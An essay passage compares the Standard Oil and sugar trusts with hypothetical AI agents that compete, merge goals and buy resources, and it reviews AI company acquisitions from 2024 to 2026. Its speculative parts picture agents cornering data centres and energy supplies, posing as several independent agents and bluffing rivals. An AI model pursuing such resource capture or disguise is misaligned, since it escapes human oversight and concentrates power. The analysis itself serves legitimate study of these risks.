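In 1911, the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil for anticompetitive conduct that included local price cutting, and the government also won its case against American Tobacco. These rulings led the sugar trust to give up control of the company it had formed from the three refiners in 1900, although its own case continued until 1922. It is hard to tell how much the break-up of Standard added to the effect of competition, since the number of rival refineries had more than tripled before the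 ruling. The law mattered more in sugar, where the trust and the company it controlled had generally held over 80% of eastern refining capacity for the previous ten years, and the trust might well have kept that control without the threat of a break-up.

### Which of these brakes would work on software agents?

New rivals might appear faster in a world of AI agents. In the sugar industry, most entrants were refiners who had sold out in 1887, or their brothers and sons, because few other people knew how to run a refinery. McGee thought a rival's skilled staff could be harder to replace than its buildings, and that a monopolist could only hire them, pay them to retire or give them a share. If anyone could copy a capable AI, buying up the experts would do little to keep rivals out.

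But a refinery also took 12 to 18 months to build, and its owner could recover hardly any of the cost by using it for something else. Data centres and power stations are similarly slow to build, so an expansionist agent that bought the best sites and energy supplies would be in much the same position as U.S. Steel with its ore.

Price wars would probably cost AI agents less than they cost Standard Oil. Standard lost money on every extra gallon it sold below cost, but an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing. *Predatory pricing strategic theory and legal policy* warns that courts can't detect predation in software by comparing its price with its short-run cost, because that cost is about zero and no price is lower. It recommends also counting the cost of developing the product. AI services are a less extreme case, because they use computing power and electricity for every task.

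An AI agent might also find it easier to wait out a price war than an oil refiner did. A refiner that closed still had a plant to maintain and might lose its workers, but an agent could store itself and its records for almost nothing. A satiable agent that wanted to make a certain number of paintings could stop for ten years and lose little if nobody seized its resources in the meantime, though an agent responsible for watering crops couldn't stop for even one summer.

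A reputation for aggression could matter more or less among AI agents than it did among the trusts. The sugar trust kept its prices abnormally low for 18 of the 22 months before the three refiners sold in 1900. If every copy of an AI agent behaved the same way, a single attack might be enough to convince its neighbours that it was aggressive. Agents that could inspect each other's code might see through a bluff, or discover that an apparent competitor had already been bought. But an agent could pose as several independent agents more easily than American Tobacco could pose as several independent companies.

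Pressure from financiers would probably be weaker, because an AI agent with enough resources of its own, unlike a railway, wouldn't need a lender.

Courts would have to act much faster than they did against the trusts. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, but the major break-ups came only in 1911. Breaking up a company is easier than undoing a value handshake, because a court can divide shares and factories but might have no way to recover two separate goals from a merged agent. It also could not restore a satiable agent that its buyer had deleted, just as the 1911 ruling could not bring back the refineries that Standard Oil had dismantled.

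## Acquisitions among AI companies since 2024

AI companies now buy one another often enough to show what buyers do with the systems they acquire. These deals move staff, licences and customers from one set of human owners to another. No AI agent consented to any of them, and nobody negotiated over an agent's goals, so they provide little evidence about how a value handshake or buyout among AI agents would go. They can show whether a system and its purpose survive a change of owner.

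### Hiring the staff instead of buying the company

In March 2024, Microsoft hired two founders of Inflection AI and most of its roughly 70 employees. Inflection made Pi, a chatbot designed to be a supportive companion. Microsoft didn't buy the company, but it reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use Inflection's models. Inflection kept Pi running without most of the people who had been improving it, and turned to selling AI to businesses.

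The licence wasn't exclusive, so Inflection kept its own copy of the models. Its main loss was its staff, who couldn't work for both companies. A satiable agent could benefit from a similar deal by selling copies of its skills while keeping its resources and goals, although the buyer might then compete with it.

Google made a similar deal in July 2025 with Windsurf, a start-up that sold a code editor with a built-in AI agent. According to Exame's *Devin já escreve mais de 90% do código interno da Cognition* (2026), Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion for staff and licensing rights, and Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, bought what remained. Huxiu's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026) says Cognition got the editor, the intellectual property, more than 350 business customers and most of the team. Tino's *So sánh Windsurf (Devin AI) vs Cursor AI* gives a price of about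 $250 million but misdates the purchase. If that price is right, Google paid nearly ten times as much for a licence and some key staff as Cognition paid for the rest of the company.

Leading engineers can demand such sums partly because they can refuse to work for a buyer. An AI agent lacks this bargaining power if its owner can copy or retrain it.

Deals arranged as hiring and licensing might escape merger review, which usually applies to purchases of companies. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger because Microsoft had taken on Inflection's team and know-how and gained access to its models. It then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was too small a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger, but found that Inflection did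 too little business in Germany for the deal to fall under German review. The European Commission took no further action after a court ruling in another case limited its power to review small deals.

In December 2025, the chip company Nvidia made a much larger deal of this kind with Groq, a smaller chip designer. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its chief executive and other key staff. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* values the deal at $20 billion. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report, describes a US Justice Department inquiry into whether Nvidia then offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq's processors. The inquiry may not lead to any action.

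An ordinary purchase can take much longer. Nvidia announced in April 2024 that it would buy Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently, for $700 million. PYMNTS's *Nvidia's $700 Million Buyout of Run:ai Gets EU Approval, Deal Finalized* reports that the European Commission approved the deal only in December, after an in-depth review. By contrast, Inflection's former staff had already been at Microsoft for about six months when the British authority reached its decision, so it would have struggled to send them back if it had objected.

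### What happened to Windsurf's agent

Windsurf's agent, Cascade, could read all of a project's code, edit several files at once and run commands. In June 2026, Cognition merged Windsurf and Devin into a single product, Devin Desktop. When JDN reviewed it in *Test de Devin Desktop (ex Windsurf)*, Cascade was still available, but the default was Devin Local, a newer agent that could hand parts of a task to sub-agents. The reviewer expected Cognition to remove Cascade within months. According to Tino, Cascade stopped working on 1 July 2026.

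In August, DevTools Review's *Windsurf Is Now Devin Desktop* (2026) found that Windsurf's old web address permanently redirected to Devin's and that the Pro plan had risen from $15 to $20 a month.

If Tino's date is right, Cognition replaced the agent with its own about a year after buying it. Cognition kept developing the editor, and Devin Local does much the same job for the same customers, so this wasn't a killer acquisition. The job still gets done without the original agent, which might be good enough for an agent that cared about nothing else.

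JDN notes that Devin Desktop also lets people run programming agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so Cascade didn't disappear because the product could support only one agent. Cascade's owner already had a replacement, while the other agents' owners still had a reason to maintain them.

The purchase changed Cognition too. According to Huxiu, it had previously sold only Devin, marketed as an engineer that could work entirely by itself, and outside testers had found that Devin completed three of 20 real tasks. Windsurf gave Cognition a product that left the programmer in control, and it now sells both. The result looks a little like a mix of two purposes, though one that Cognition chose alone and can change whenever it likes.

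Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, said in May 2026 that more than $1 billion of new investment would let the company stay independent, Exame reports. Investors valued it at $26 billion, up from $10.2 billion about eight months earlier. Its refusal to sell doesn't suggest modest goals, because a company growing this fast can expect a much better price if it waits.

### Cursor under SpaceX

SpaceX, the rocket company that had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, took over the programming tool Cursor in stages. In April, a partnership between the two companies gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. If it didn't buy, it would pay $10 billion, which The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* describes as a break-up fee and Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) as an investment. SpaceX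 exercised the option in June. In July, before the purchase closed, it released Grok 4.5, which the two companies had trained together as one model rather than by merging two.

When the deal closed in August, Cursor said it was attracted by access to what it called the world's largest fleet of chips for training AI. Its owners seem to have had ambitious aims, since a company content to sell a good code editor would have had less use for that much computing power. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Cursor's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to about $4 billion in the previous year.

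On 30 November, SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product kept the software that coordinates Cursor's programming agents, and that SpaceX's own terminal tool now runs on this software too. Cursor lost its name and independence, but its software replaced part of SpaceX's. This resembles the sea squirts in which one colony absorbs another's body but ends up producing the absorbed colony's young.

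Cursor still aims to help people spend less time writing code, but it now also describes itself as one place where SpaceX's AI will become useful.

The change of owner also put Cursor's access to some AI models at risk. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop providing its models to Cursor on 12 November. Their contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

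Cursor stood to lose fairly little from OpenAI pulling its models, compared with the size of the SpaceX deal. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI served 5% of the tool's customers. If those customers brought in 5% of Cursor's revenue, losing all of them would have cost it about $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of what SpaceX paid.

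In the end, OpenAI didn't cut off access. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, then announced a new agreement on 2 December. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that the agreement has stronger protections governing the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. The right to cancel may have helped OpenAI get those protections, although OpenAI credited technical progress by the two teams.

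AI agents could use similar clauses. A satiable agent that supplied electricity to a trusted neighbour could reserve the right to stop if someone else bought the neighbour. The clause would be much less useful if the agent had sold its power station, because it would have no electricity to withhold.

A supplier may also act before any sale takes place. AI Central reports that Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to its Claude models in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, which it never did. An agent that relies on one supplier could therefore be harmed by a rumour that its owner was about to sell. But suppliers don't always object to a new owner. After SpaceX bought Cursor, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

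### Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion. The site hosts more than three million models and has 18 million users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so as of December 2026 it is too early to tell how it will run the site.

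Lilly's *It's Official* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 that would have valued Hugging Face at $7 billion. He has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Under the new deal, Hugging Face's investors will receive about $11.9 billion, about 70% more than that valuation, and employees who join Nvidia could receive up to about $1 billion in shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. The higher price may have changed Delangue's mind, but selling the company is a different decision from selling a stake, and Nvidia's promises may also have mattered.

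Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. The Indian Express reports that people on social media objected that Nvidia could still make the site's models run fastest on its own hardware. Doing so would undermine the purpose of the promise without breaking it. Similarly, a merged agent could follow its agreed goal but rely on forecasts that favoured one of its parent agents.

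Nvidia has a strong reason to reassure regulators now, but the promise will also be easier to break once it controls the site. According to NDTV, one of the Justice Department's questions is whether buying the site would give Nvidia control of a basic channel through which AI is distributed. If regulators made Huang's promises a condition of approval, they could enforce those promises afterwards.

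Run:ai's software worked only with Nvidia's chips, and the company said it would publish the code so that others could adapt it for different ones. Publishing code is harder to reverse than making a promise, because a new owner can't easily take back what other people have already copied. Developers could similarly keep their own copies of the open models hosted on Hugging Face, although moving its 18 million users to another site would be much harder.

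### A token merger that partly came apart

The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance was designed as a merger between equals. In March 2024, Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol, three projects building AI agents and related services, announced that they would combine their crypto tokens, which people used to invest in each project and pay for its services. Fetch.ai's token was to become the joint token, and holders of Ocean's token could exchange each one for about 0.433 of Fetch.ai's. The projects kept their own organisations and software.

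Ocean withdrew from the merger in October 2025. Its data-sharing system could continue because the merger had never absorbed it, but the money was harder to separate because many holders had already exchanged their tokens. Fetch.ai also accused Ocean of converting a large quantity of its own tokens and selling them. Ocean denied wrongdoing.

The fixed exchange rate was partly like the weights in a value handshake, since it set each side's share once, using values at the time. A partner whose prospects later improved would keep the same share and so have a reason to leave. Ocean could leave for such a reason because it still existed separately, unlike an AI after a value handshake.

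### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. Under the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever used the clause. Its board discussed a merger with Anthropic in November 2023, after dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nothing made public shows that the board was applying the charter. Altman soon returned, and the companies did not merge.

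The clause in OpenAI's charter covers only rivals with similar values, so it would offer little to an agent with a very different goal. OpenAI would also decide whether a rival qualified, at a time when it could lose an enormous amount by giving way. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so a rival can't know in advance whether it would get computing power, staff or only advice.
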